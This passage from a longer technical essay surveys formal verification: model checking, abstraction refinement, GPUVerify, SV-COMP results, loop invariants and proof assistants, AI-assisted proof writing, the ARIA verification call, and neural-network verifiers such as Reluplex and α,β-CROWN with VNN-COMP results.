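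Induction can prove the property with a much smaller *k*. The solver first checks that no violation occurs within *k* steps of the start. It then checks that a run starting from any state and satisfying the property for *k* steps cannot violate it at the next step. If both checks succeed, the property always holds.

The second check can fail for a correct program because it includes runs that begin in unreachable states. One unreachable state of the correct buffer program has both counters at 0, both processes at their tests and two messages in the buffer. From there, the producer's test gives 0, so the producer goes ahead although the buffer is full. Increasing *k* does not help, because the consumer can test the counters and wait any number of times before the producer moves. Excluding runs that repeat a state makes the method complete for finite systems, but the necessary *k* may be very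 large. Adding an invariant that excludes the unreachable state, such as one that relates the number of messages to the counters, is often better.

Bounded searches can be useful even without a proof. Donaldson and his collaborators examined the rules of two languages for programming graphics processors, using a tool that tries all examples up to a chosen size. Every problem they found appeared in an example of modest size. After correcting the rules, they searched well beyond the size of the last problematic example and found no more problems. This agrees with the small scope hypothesis, the idea that most defects show up in some small instance, though a larger example could still reveal a problem.

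### Abstraction and refinement

An abstraction is a simpler model in which one state represents many states of the real system. Emerson and colleagues require that the real initial state correspond to the abstract initial state, that every real transition have an abstract counterpart, and that merged states agree on every fact the property mentions. The abstract model can then do everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If every run of the abstract model satisfies a property, so does every run of the real system. This does not apply to properties that require some run to exist, such as that a robot can always return to its charging station, because the real system may lack the run found in the abstract model.

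An engineer could shrink the state space by replacing the robot's camera and neural network with a component that reports "person" or "no person" arbitrarily in each cycle. The model checker would then consider two outcomes per cycle instead of 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible frames. If motor control keeps to walking speed after every report of a person in this model, it will do so with any network, but the proof does not establish whether the network's reports are correct.

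Abstraction can cause false alarms, since a violation in the abstract model may be impossible in the real system. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement handles these automatically. The checker tries to replay each counterexample from the abstract model in the real system. If the replay works, the fault is real. Otherwise, the checker uses the counterexample to identify the missing detail, adds it to the abstract model and starts again.

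For the buffer program, one might begin with the model that tracks only the number of messages and the positions of the processes. This model rejects both the correct and faulty versions, and the counterexample in each case is the seven-step path seen earlier. The path can be replayed in the faulty program, where *k* = 2, but in the correct program, where *k* = 3, the replay fails at the seventh step because *s* − *r* is 2 and the producer waits.

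The checker could therefore add the value of *s* − *r* modulo 3 to the model. The new model has 15 reachable states, none of which violates the property, so the correct program passes. The original model has 45 reachable states; the new one has fewer because it records the difference between the counters but not the counters themselves. For a buffer of capacity 100 with counters that return to zero at 101, the same abstraction reduces the number of reachable states from 90,597 to 897.

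Many software model checkers use this method, including the one from Microsoft's SLAM project, which led to a tool for verifying device drivers. But it can fail to finish if each refinement removes one false alarm and reveals another.

Suppose a robot loads any number of parcels, adding one to two counters, *loaded* and *logged*, for each. It then unloads them, subtracting one from both counters each time, until *loaded* is 0. The property to check is that *logged* is then also 0. A model that records only whether each counter is 0 gives a false alarm with one parcel, because both counters are above 0 after loading and the model does not record whether they will reach 0 together. If the checker also records whether each counter is 1, it gives a false alarm with two parcels, and recording whether each is 2 leads to one with three. The fact that *loaded* always equals *logged* would prove the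 property, but the checker may never add it. Donaldson lists this divergence among the method's limitations. Better refinement rules can avoid it in many cases but not all, because the underlying problem is undecidable for programs with unbounded counters.

### GPUVerify

Researchers can also design an abstraction by hand for one type of fault. Donaldson and his collaborators at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research did this in GPUVerify, a project they started in 2011. The tool checks GPU kernels, functions that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run simultaneously, for data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which access comes first.

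If each of 1,024 threads takes a single step, there are about 10²⁶⁴⁰ possible orders. Most kernels at the time GPUVerify was developed synchronised their threads only at barriers, points that all threads must reach before any can continue. Such a kernel behaves the same way in every order if it has no races, so GPUVerify can examine a single order, provided that it detects any race.

Turning a GPU kernel into a sequential program still leaves the work of thousands of threads to check. A race is a conflict between exactly two threads, so GPUVerify models only two, whose IDs can be any two different numbers. It assumes that the other threads may have written anything to shared memory. A proof for this arbitrary pair covers all 523,776 pairs among 1,024 threads.

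If each thread writes only to the array element that matches its own number, the proof is simple because threads with different numbers write to different elements. In other kernels, each thread looks up which element to write to in a table that other threads have filled in. Such a kernel has no race if the entries are all different, but GPUVerify reports a possible race anyway because its model discards what the other threads wrote. The team later let users supply the missing facts by hand. Few kernels depended on data in this way, and Donaldson considers the two-thread abstraction a good trade-off.

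Loops were harder because verifying them requires invariants that GPU programmers could not reasonably be expected to write. GPUVerify guessed many candidate invariants from patterns common in real kernels, then repeatedly discarded those it could not prove until it could prove all the remaining ones together. This often worked, but when it failed, the user received a report that looked just like one for a real race. Adding more candidates made verification slower and its duration harder to predict.

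The tool relies on SMT solvers, which are like SAT solvers but also handle arithmetic and other data types. The solvers performed very well on some kernels and very badly on others, and performance could change dramatically when the team switched solvers. One optimisation simplified the programs for the solver but made some of them much slower to verify, often for no apparent reason.

The team tested GPUVerify on every public GPU benchmark suite they could find and discovered several real races. Rightware, a company that makes benchmarks, used the tool to check its own suite for races and found a defect. Donaldson concludes that GPUVerify handled most kernels from real benchmark suites because it used an abstraction designed for one domain, not because of a general advance in verification. The tool was ultimately limited by the unpredictability of its automated reasoning rather than by the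 size of the kernels.

### How current tools perform

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) gives a broader picture of automatic tools. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest round, which compared 74 verifiers. There were 36,402 tasks for C and 1,731 for Java, each consisting of a program, a property and the expected answer. The properties for C included termination and the absence of data races, memory errors and integer overflows. Tools had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each task.

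A tool gains two points for correctly reporting that a program satisfies the property and one for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for reporting that a faulty program is correct. For many tasks, the tool must also supply a witness, such as a set of invariants or the path to a violation, and it earns points only if a separate program confirms the witness.

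The penalties make guessing a poor strategy. In the largest category, which asks whether a program can reach a forbidden point in its code, SV-COMP (2026) lists 11,308 correct programs and 3,067 faulty ones. A tool that called all of them correct would be right 79 per cent of the time. Scoring weights the category's 14 groups of programs equally, so the tool would score about −155,000 points, even if all its witnesses passed.

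The table shows the winner in each main category for C. A task counts as solved only if the tool received points for it.

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden points in code | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 56% | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 92% | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | Deagle | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 82% | 0 | 0 |
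| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 83% | 1 | 0 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 44% | 0 | 0 |
| All C tasks | 36,402 | UAutomizer | 45% | 7 | 3 |

CPAchecker solved 59 per cent of the C tasks, more than the overall winner, but came second because the overall score gives each category equal weight regardless of how many tasks it contains. The winner solved 44 per cent of the tasks in the software systems category, which draws on real software such as Linux device drivers and is probably the best guide to what an engineer can expect when verifying a large program.

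The percentages depend heavily on which programs the organisers include. SV-COMP's detailed results show that 3,271 of the 4,145 memory safety tasks come from Juliet, a collection of small artificial test programs. CPAchecker scored the maximum of 4,709 points on these but only 319 out of 515 on a set of programs that make heavy use of dynamically allocated memory. Its results also vary widely in the largest category, from 927 out of 929 points on variants of common designs to 327 out of 1,951 on programs derived from hardware. A tool's overall percentage therefore doesn't give the probability that it will solve a particular engineer's problem.

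Wrong answers were rare among the overall leaders. UAutomizer gave 10 wrong answers and about 17,300 correct ones, including those whose witnesses no program confirmed. However, a high rank does not guarantee reliability. The tool iekke came third in concurrency despite 44 false alarms and 22 wrong proofs, because it solved 2,473 tasks. To someone judging a claim that a program is correct, a tool's record of wrong proofs matters more than its rank.

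Beyer and Strejček conclude that the tools have made good progress, but that even the best are far from solving all the tasks and still make some mistakes.

### What AI changes

Donaldson expects AI to make a great difference to writing proofs, but he is less sure that it will fundamentally change automatic methods such as model checking. These methods are limited by undecidability and by the computing resources that hard problems require. In his words, "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller".

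He expects AI to help with the unpredictability that caused problems in GPUVerify. If a proof stopped working after a tool update, an AI agent could try different solver settings, rewrite the formulas or adjust the invariants until the proof worked again. AI could also speed up research by making it easier to try new verification algorithms and prove them sound.

Donaldson considers the objection that AI has shown great promise at searching for proofs, even though that search is intractable too. He suspects writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a hard combinatorial problem, which would explain why language models are good at it.

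Choosing an abstraction may be more like writing a proof than searching states. The buffer of capacity 100 has 90,597 reachable states, but tracking the difference between the counters leaves 897, and a language model might suggest that abstraction. If a conventional tool then checks that the abstraction is valid, a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a wrong proof.

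## Proving code correct without listing its states

In the parcel example, a model checker could keep adding details about particular numbers of parcels and never finish. Yet the single fact that *loaded* always equals *logged* covers every number. Deductive verification proves programs correct from facts like this by applying the rules of logic to the program's text. It works even when a program has infinitely many states, but somebody has to find the right facts.

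### A loop and its invariant

The code that counts bright pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ paths, but proving it correct needs only one invariant. The invariant below is for an image of *n* pixels, numbered from 0, where a pixel is bright if its grey level is above 127.

```
i := 0
bright := 0
while i < n:
    if pixel[i] > 127:
        bright := bright + 1
    i := i + 1
```

When the loop ends, *bright* should equal the number of bright pixels in the image. Let *count*(*i*) be the number of bright pixels among the first *i* pixels. The invariant is that *bright* = *count*(*i*) and *i* ≤ *n*. The proof consists of three checks.

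Both variables start at 0. This satisfies the invariant, because the first zero pixels include no bright ones and *n* cannot be negative.

Next, suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs once more. The loop runs only if *i* < *n*, so *i* is still at most *n* after increasing by one. If the pixel is bright, *bright* and *count*(*i*) both increase by one; otherwise, neither changes. They remain equal in both cases, so the iteration preserves the invariant.

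Finally, the loop stops only when *i* < *n* is false. Since *i* ≤ *n* still holds, *i* must equal *n*, so *bright* = *count*(*n*), the number of bright pixels in the whole image.

The preservation check assumes nothing about *i*, *n* or the pixels except the invariant, so it covers every iteration of every run, for images of any size. The invariant holds after either branch of the `if`, so the number of paths does not matter.

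These checks prove that the result is correct if the loop ends. The loop must end because *n* − *i* falls by one in each iteration and cannot go below zero.

### True properties that fail the check

A condition can hold in every reachable state and still fail the preservation check. Such a condition is true but not inductive.

Suppose the robot divides *bright* by *n* to get the share of bright pixels, and an engineer wants to prove only that *bright* ≤ *n*, so that the share never exceeds 100 per cent. This condition holds in every run, but it also allows a state in which *i* = 0 and *bright* = *n*. If pixel 0 is bright, the next iteration from that state raises *bright* to *n* + 1. No run reaches this state, but the check has to include it because the condition doesn't rule it out.

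The remedy is to prove the stronger property that *bright* ≤ *i* and *i* ≤ *n*, which implies that *bright* ≤ *n*. Each iteration adds exactly one to *i* and at most one to *bright*, so it preserves both inequalities. The stronger property is easier to prove here because, when checking that an iteration preserves it, we can assume that both inequalities held before the iteration.

The buffer program needs the same kind of repair. Induction failed on it because of an unreachable state with both counters at 0 and two messages in the buffer. Let *d* stand for *s* − *r* modulo *k*. The following three conditions are inductive when taken together:

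- The number of messages in the buffer equals *d*, plus one if the producer has put in a message but not yet updated *s*, minus one if the consumer has taken out a message but not yet updated *r*.
- *d* is at most *b*, and at most *b* − 1 while the producer is between passing its test and updating *s*.
- *d* is at least 1 while the consumer is between passing its test and updating *r*.

When the producer is about to add a message, *d* is at most *b* − 1 and the buffer holds at most *d* messages, so there is room for another. For *b* = 2 and *k* = 3, the conditions hold in exactly the 45 reachable states. For a capacity of 100 and counters that return to zero at 101, the same three conditions describe all 90,597 reachable states.

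Every true safety property follows from some inductive invariant, because the set of reachable states is itself such an invariant. But no algorithm can find a usable invariant for every correct program, because that would decide an undecidable problem. For most of the field's history, people had to find the difficult invariants.

### Proof assistants and annotated programs

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, describes a verified program as an implementation, a specification and a proof. Tools differ mainly in how the user supplies the proof.

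In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user states a theorem and then writes commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For the pixel loop, one tactic might start an induction on *i*, leaving one goal for *i* = 0 and another for the step from *i* to *i* + 1. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. For Donaldson, the great advantage of proof assistants is that users can make the argument as intricate as the program requires, if they are willing to do the work.

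In Dafny, or in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, the user writes the specification and the invariants into the program as annotations. The pixel loop would need one line for the intended result and two for the invariant. The tool turns the annotated program into logical formulas called verification conditions, which correspond to the three checks above, and passes them to an SMT solver. If the solver proves them all, the user need not write any proof steps. Otherwise, the user can add what *AlgoVeri* calls ghost code, which guides the solver but has no effect when the program runs.

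This second approach usually requires less writing but gives the user less control. According to Donaldson, a failed attempt gives users little indication of what to change, because they cannot see how their annotations affect the solver.

### The traditional cost

Two of the best-known verified programs are seL4, an operating system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Their developers verified them using proof assistants.

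The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Donaldson reports that its refinement proofs, which show that the C code does only what a more abstract description of the kernel allows, take up about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of C. Libraries and other supporting material bring the total to about 200,000 lines. CompCert's developers wrote 42,000 lines in Rocq, which was then called Coq. About 6,000 of these are the compiler itself, 4,000 define what programs in its various languages mean, and the other 32,000 prove the compiler correct, more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler.

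*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a figure of about 27 person-years for seL4's 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The higher line count probably includes the kernel's assembly code. For CompCert, the call gives six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. These figures probably differ from those in the 2009 publication that Donaldson cites because the project has grown since then.

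Larger programs may take more effort to verify than these rates suggest. Donaldson cites a study of the seL4 proofs and other large verification projects suggesting that proof length grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If so, a statement twice as large needs a proof about four times as long.

The work is also hard to plan. Donaldson writes that users of a proof assistant never know how close they are to finishing. A minor lemma may turn out to need an extra assumption, which the user must then add to every theorem that depends on it. A subtle flaw in a definition may also make the main theorem false as stated.

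Re-verifying a program after a change can also take a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a feature called reply capabilities to the kernel, re-verifying it took about a person-year. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted this kind of problem in a 1979 critique of formal verification. They argued that real programs need constant modification, and that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

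### Proofs that stop working

Proofs in tools like Dafny can break even if the program's behaviour does not change. Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a proof fail or run out of time, a problem known as proof instability.

When a harmless edit makes a proof fail, the cause is often a statement that begins with "for every", such as "for every pixel, the grey level is between 0 and 255". The solver cannot try every pixel, so it looks for patterns in the text of the formulas to choose which pixels to apply the statement to. A harmless edit can change those choices, and the proof fails if they produce too many useless facts or leave out a necessary one.

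Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has used Dafny heavily and helped develop it, has identified instability as one obstacle to its adoption. According to Donaldson, AWS reported that verified code in production projects stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. The company has published advice on structuring Dafny programs to reduce the risk. Engineers on AWS's verified authorization engine, which decides whether to grant access requests, reported that the problem grew with the amount of code until it delayed deployments.

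Instability costs engineers time, but it does not make a verifier unsound.

### Models propose, checkers reject

Invariants and proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so finding them is a good task for language models. Suppose a model generates *bright* ≤ *n* as the invariant for the pixel loop. The verifier rejects it because the preservation check fails. Given the error message, the model generates *bright* ≤ *i* and *i* ≤ *n*, which passes. If it had generated *bright* ≤ *i* + 5 instead of *bright* ≤ *i*, the start and preservation checks would have succeeded, but the verifier would have rejected the invariant because it implies only that *bright* ≤ *n* + 5.

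People don't need to trust the model that writes a proof, as long as the proof checker works correctly. But the checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted, so a person still has to review the specification.

Donaldson considers the leading models of late 2025, especially Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a step change in writing formal proofs. With no previous experience of Lean, he used AI to prove a theorem about which sets of data a random generator can produce, and made rapid progress on a sizeable proof. This is one expert's experience, and he now has funding for a project based on the same idea. However, he had earlier moved from formal methods to testing, which suggests that he is not easily optimistic about formal methods.

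He also cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after a program changes. If they can do this reliably, the argument by DeMillo and colleagues becomes much weaker, and updates like the one that took the seL4 team a person-year could become routine. He adds that these benefits require access to the best models and a lot of computing.

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models such a process as four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and getting the solver to prove the result. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, independently of earlier attempts, a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole process takes 4/δ. With δ = 0.5, the average is eight attempts, and the chance of needing more than 16 is about 1 per cent. With δ = 0.1, the average is 40.

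The formula is useful for budgeting, but it follows directly from the assumption that δ is constant and above zero. The paper tested it in more than 90,000 trials, all of which succeeded, but these were simulations that made the same assumption. In practice, a model may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. If the program is faulty and the model isn't allowed to change the code, δ is zero at the last stage, and no number of attempts will produce a proof.

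### Results on benchmarks

The call from ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues. Given a specification, models had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Models have improved since then, so these figures are probably too low for the best current ones.

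Part of the difference is presumably that Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a model working in Lean has to write itself. But if the tasks in one language are harder than those in another, the percentages do not measure how much the choice of tool matters. *AlgoVeri* addresses this by setting classical algorithms, such as linear search, as tasks in all three languages.

*VERINA* (2025), another benchmark for verified code, uses only Lean. It cites the growing use of Lean for production software as a reason for this choice. One tool, Aeneas, translates Rust programs into Lean, where developers can prove properties of them. *VERINA* also argues that the main difficulties are largely the same in Lean as in Dafny and Verus, which would mean progress in one carries over to the others.

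Short, self-contained tasks leave out much of what made seL4 so laborious to verify, because a theorem about a real system depends on many definitions and lemmas elsewhere in the project. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tests whether models can prove 500 statements from existing open-source Lean verification projects, with the rest of each project available. The models had only modest success, and they did worse as the chains of dependencies became longer. Giving them a hand-picked selection of the relevant material helped, but they still failed on many statements. Models therefore have difficulty both finding the right definitions and reasoning about concepts that exist only within one project.

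For someone planning to verify a large system, *VeriSoftBench* is probably a better guide than the 82 per cent for Dafny. But it dates from February 2026, and companies have invested heavily in this area since. Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence hope to verify the world's software with AI systems that write Lean. Experts need years to verify software by hand, and &Truth and others are trying to reduce this to hours or days. Metz also reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove theorems. Software is messier than mathematics, and somebody must first write down how each program should behave.

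### Keystone and the ARIA call

In the Keystone project, Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland plan to use AI and proof assistants to build verified software for inference serving, which means running a trained language model and returning its answers to many users at once. A fault in such software could let an attacker shut down the service, or could expose one customer's data to another whose requests run on the same graphics processor.

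Inference serving has an unusually clean specification for a large software system. A language model computes its next token, a word or piece of a word, as a function of its weights and the preceding tokens. A short, slow program could compute this function. Real servers are much more complicated because they have to be fast. They divide their working memory into small blocks, reuse earlier results when two requests begin with the same text, and add new requests to a batch that is already running. The aim is to prove that a server with these optimisations still computes the same function as the short program. The specification also has to account for rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a result.

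ARIA funds Keystone through its May 2026 call, which offers £20 million to test whether AI can make formal verification practical for cybersecurity. ARIA planned to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, mostly for computing and staff, with typically two to four people per team. Teams may budget up to £200,000 on average for computing per eight-week cycle, so ARIA does not expect AI-written proofs to be cheap.

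In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. A separate group then spends a week attacking it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attacks are necessary because a specification can omit something that matters. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs so outsiders can check what they have proved.

### Which parts of AI-enabled software this reaches

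Engineers can state correctness conditions for much of the software around a trained component. A device driver should never write outside the memory assigned to it. The warehouse robot's planner should return only routes that connect the start to the destination and avoid blocked aisles. The motor controller should keep the robot to walking speed whenever the latest report shows a person nearby or the report is too old to rely on.

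A permission check can make the number of possible behaviours irrelevant. No tool could test all 10³⁹ action sequences of the language-model agent considered earlier. ARIA suggests building a verified runtime in which an agent needs an unforgeable token for every file, tool or network address it uses. The invariant would be that the agent has used only things it held a token for. The runtime would block any action that would break the invariant, so every step would preserve it. The proof would hold whatever the agent did, even if an attacker had taken control of it.

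Such a proof does not show that the agent uses its permissions well. An agent with a token for deleting files can still delete the wrong file. ARIA makes the same distinction in another example, a system that sends every output of an AI model through a series of checks before releasing it. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks can detect harmful content.

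The trained function usually has no specification against which its outputs could be proved correct. If the robot ran its neural network on a fully verified inference server, the server would compute exactly the function that training produced. If that function returned "no person" for an image of somebody standing in the aisle, the server would report "no person" and the proof of the server's correctness would still be valid.

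## Verifying a neural network on its own

A verified server computes exactly the function that training produced, but that function may not have the properties an engineer wants. Checking for them is in one respect simpler than checking the robot's four processes, because a feed-forward network has no loops, scheduler or memory of earlier inputs, so there are no long runs to explore. The difficulty comes from the number of possible inputs and the number of ways the network's units can respond to them.

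### The problem and its complexity

Let *f* be the function a network computes, *X* a set of inputs and *Y* a set of acceptable outputs. The problem is to decide whether *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. Most verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. If they prove that none exists, the property holds. For the warehouse robot, *X* might contain every frame that differs from one photograph of a person by at most two grey levels per pixel, and *Y* might contain every output that scores "person" above "no person".

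A ReLU unit is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes its input through. Fixing the on/off pattern of all the units reduces the network to a linear function, and linear programming can then quickly check whether the part of *X* where that pattern occurs contains a counterexample. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

As with the buffer program, the product is only an upper bound. Suppose a network has five inputs and 50 units in its first layer. Each unit switches on or off across a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries divide the space into at most 2,369,936 regions. Each region has one on/off pattern, so the rest of the roughly 10¹⁵ patterns cannot occur. Later layers divide these regions further.

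*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because, given the right on/off pattern for the ReLUs, linear programming can confirm the counterexample. The proof that it is as hard as any problem in NP translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

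Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks built in this way. A formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses becomes a network with *v* inputs, *c* + 2*v* hidden units and two outputs. One construction of that size works as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- Each clause gets one unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause above, this is ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃), which is 1 only when *x*₂ is true and the other two are false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
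- Each variable gets two units, which compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1). This is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these values, so it is 0 only if no input is a fraction.

The 3-SAT formula can be satisfied exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The corresponding question is even harder for recurrent networks, which process sequences of any length; Bollig shows that it is undecidable.

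### Bounds and a split

The smallest useful example has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

This is the distance of *x* from zero, so *y* never exceeds 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the method does not account for the two units sharing an input.

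Splitting the range at *x* = 0 solves the problem. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1. So *y* ≤ 1 in both halves, and showing this takes two easy calculations. In a deep network, the intervals get looser with each layer and there are far too many units to split them all, so later methods try to split as little as possible.

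### Constraint solving and Reluplex

An engineer can also describe the network exactly as a set of constraints. For a ReLU unit with input *z* and output *a*, either *z* ≤ 0 and *a* = 0, or *z* ≥ 0 and *a* = *z*. The engineer adds the limits on *x* and the negation of the property, here *y* > 1.5, and passes everything to a solver. If *x* ≥ 0, then *y* = *x* ≤ 1, which contradicts *y* > 1.5. The other case fails in the same way, so the property holds.

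This is both sound and complete if the solver calculates exactly, but checking the cases one by one would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ of them for a network with 300 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent and fixes these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only if that unit needs repeated fixes, and in practice it can leave many units unsplit.

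Katz and colleagues tried verifying 45 networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they checked is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the one being advised.

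Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it. It found counterexamples in 35 networks to another property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The longest successful proof took about 50 hours, and some queries did not finish. These networks were much larger than any verified before.

ACAS Xu is still a standard test. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries about it, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They found that 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to have cut the time from days to less than two minutes on its own.

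### Relaxation and branch-and-bound

Most of the leading tools now replace the bend in each ReLU with straight lines. If the input *z* of a unit lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

The right-hand side is the straight line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. In the example above, it gives ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1 without a split. Lines work here because, unlike intervals, they preserve how each unit depends on the input.

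They do not always succeed. The network

*y* = ReLU(*x* + 1) + ReLU(−*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

outputs exactly 1 for every *x* between −1 and 1, while intervals give only *y* ≤ 3. Because the last unit has a minus sign, an upper bound on *y* needs a line below that unit. Any line α*x* will do if α is between 0 and 1. The first unit is always on, so it equals *x* + 1, and the bound becomes

*y* ≤ 1.5 + (0.5 − α)*x*.

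The right-hand side has a maximum of 2 when α = 0 or α = 1, and 1.5 when α = 0.5. No slope gives a maximum below 1.5, so this relaxation cannot prove that *y* ≤ 1.2. Splitting at *x* = 0 gives an upper bound of exactly 1 in each half.

Branch-and-bound combines bounding and splitting. The tool computes a bound for the whole input region *X*. If the bound is too weak to prove the property, the tool splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by assuming that a particular unit is on in one part and off in the other. It then computes tighter bounds for each part, discards the parts where the property is proved, and splits the rest again. Most tools also search for counterexamples by moving an input step by step toward a violation. For ReLU networks the process must end, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed as on or off. A network with *n* units may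 need 2ⁿ parts in the worst case, but a good bound can eliminate many on/off patterns at once.

Dividing the inputs works well for the five numbers of ACAS Xu but badly for the 4,096 pixels of the robot's camera, where splitting units is usually better. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition in 2025 and 2026, adjusts the slopes α to get the tightest bound and uses a second set of numbers, β, to account for the splits already made. Graphics processors can do these calculations for many parts at once.

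### What current tools can verify

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run since 2020. Participants propose sets of queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The table combines results from 2026 with some from 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results. Where time limits vary between queries, the table gives an average.

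| Networks | Year | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries | Time limit | Solved by best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2026 | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 2025 | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| Image generators with a checking network | 2026 | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 min | 95% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 2026 | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 30 s | 84% |
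| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2026 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 2025 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 2025 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | up to 20 min | 100% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved every query about it, but some of those queries allow only one pixel to change. The image generators are also large, but only five numbers vary in their queries. The vision transformers are among the smallest networks and have the lowest share of solved queries.

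The percentages also depend on how people chose the queries. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer queries, removed those that a simple bound could prove. Other sets contain many easy ones. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the 2026 main track, or nearly half. The winner solved 3,164, or roughly 94 per cent, though almost a third of the queries come from the sentence classifiers alone.

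Verifiers have improved on the harder sets. α,β-CROWN solved 80 per cent of CIFAR-100 queries in 2026, up from 64.5 per cent in 2025. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck solved 3,108 queries in the main track and gave no incorrect answers, which is some evidence that AI can help to build verifiers.

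Training can also make networks easier to verify, but it lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained to be provably robust classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. It was both correct and provably robust on 66.0 per cent when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design was correct on 57.2 per cent and both correct and provably robust on 35.5 per cent. Even for networks trained in this way, α,β-CROWN did not finish 2,994 of 60,000 queries within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

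### Which properties people can state

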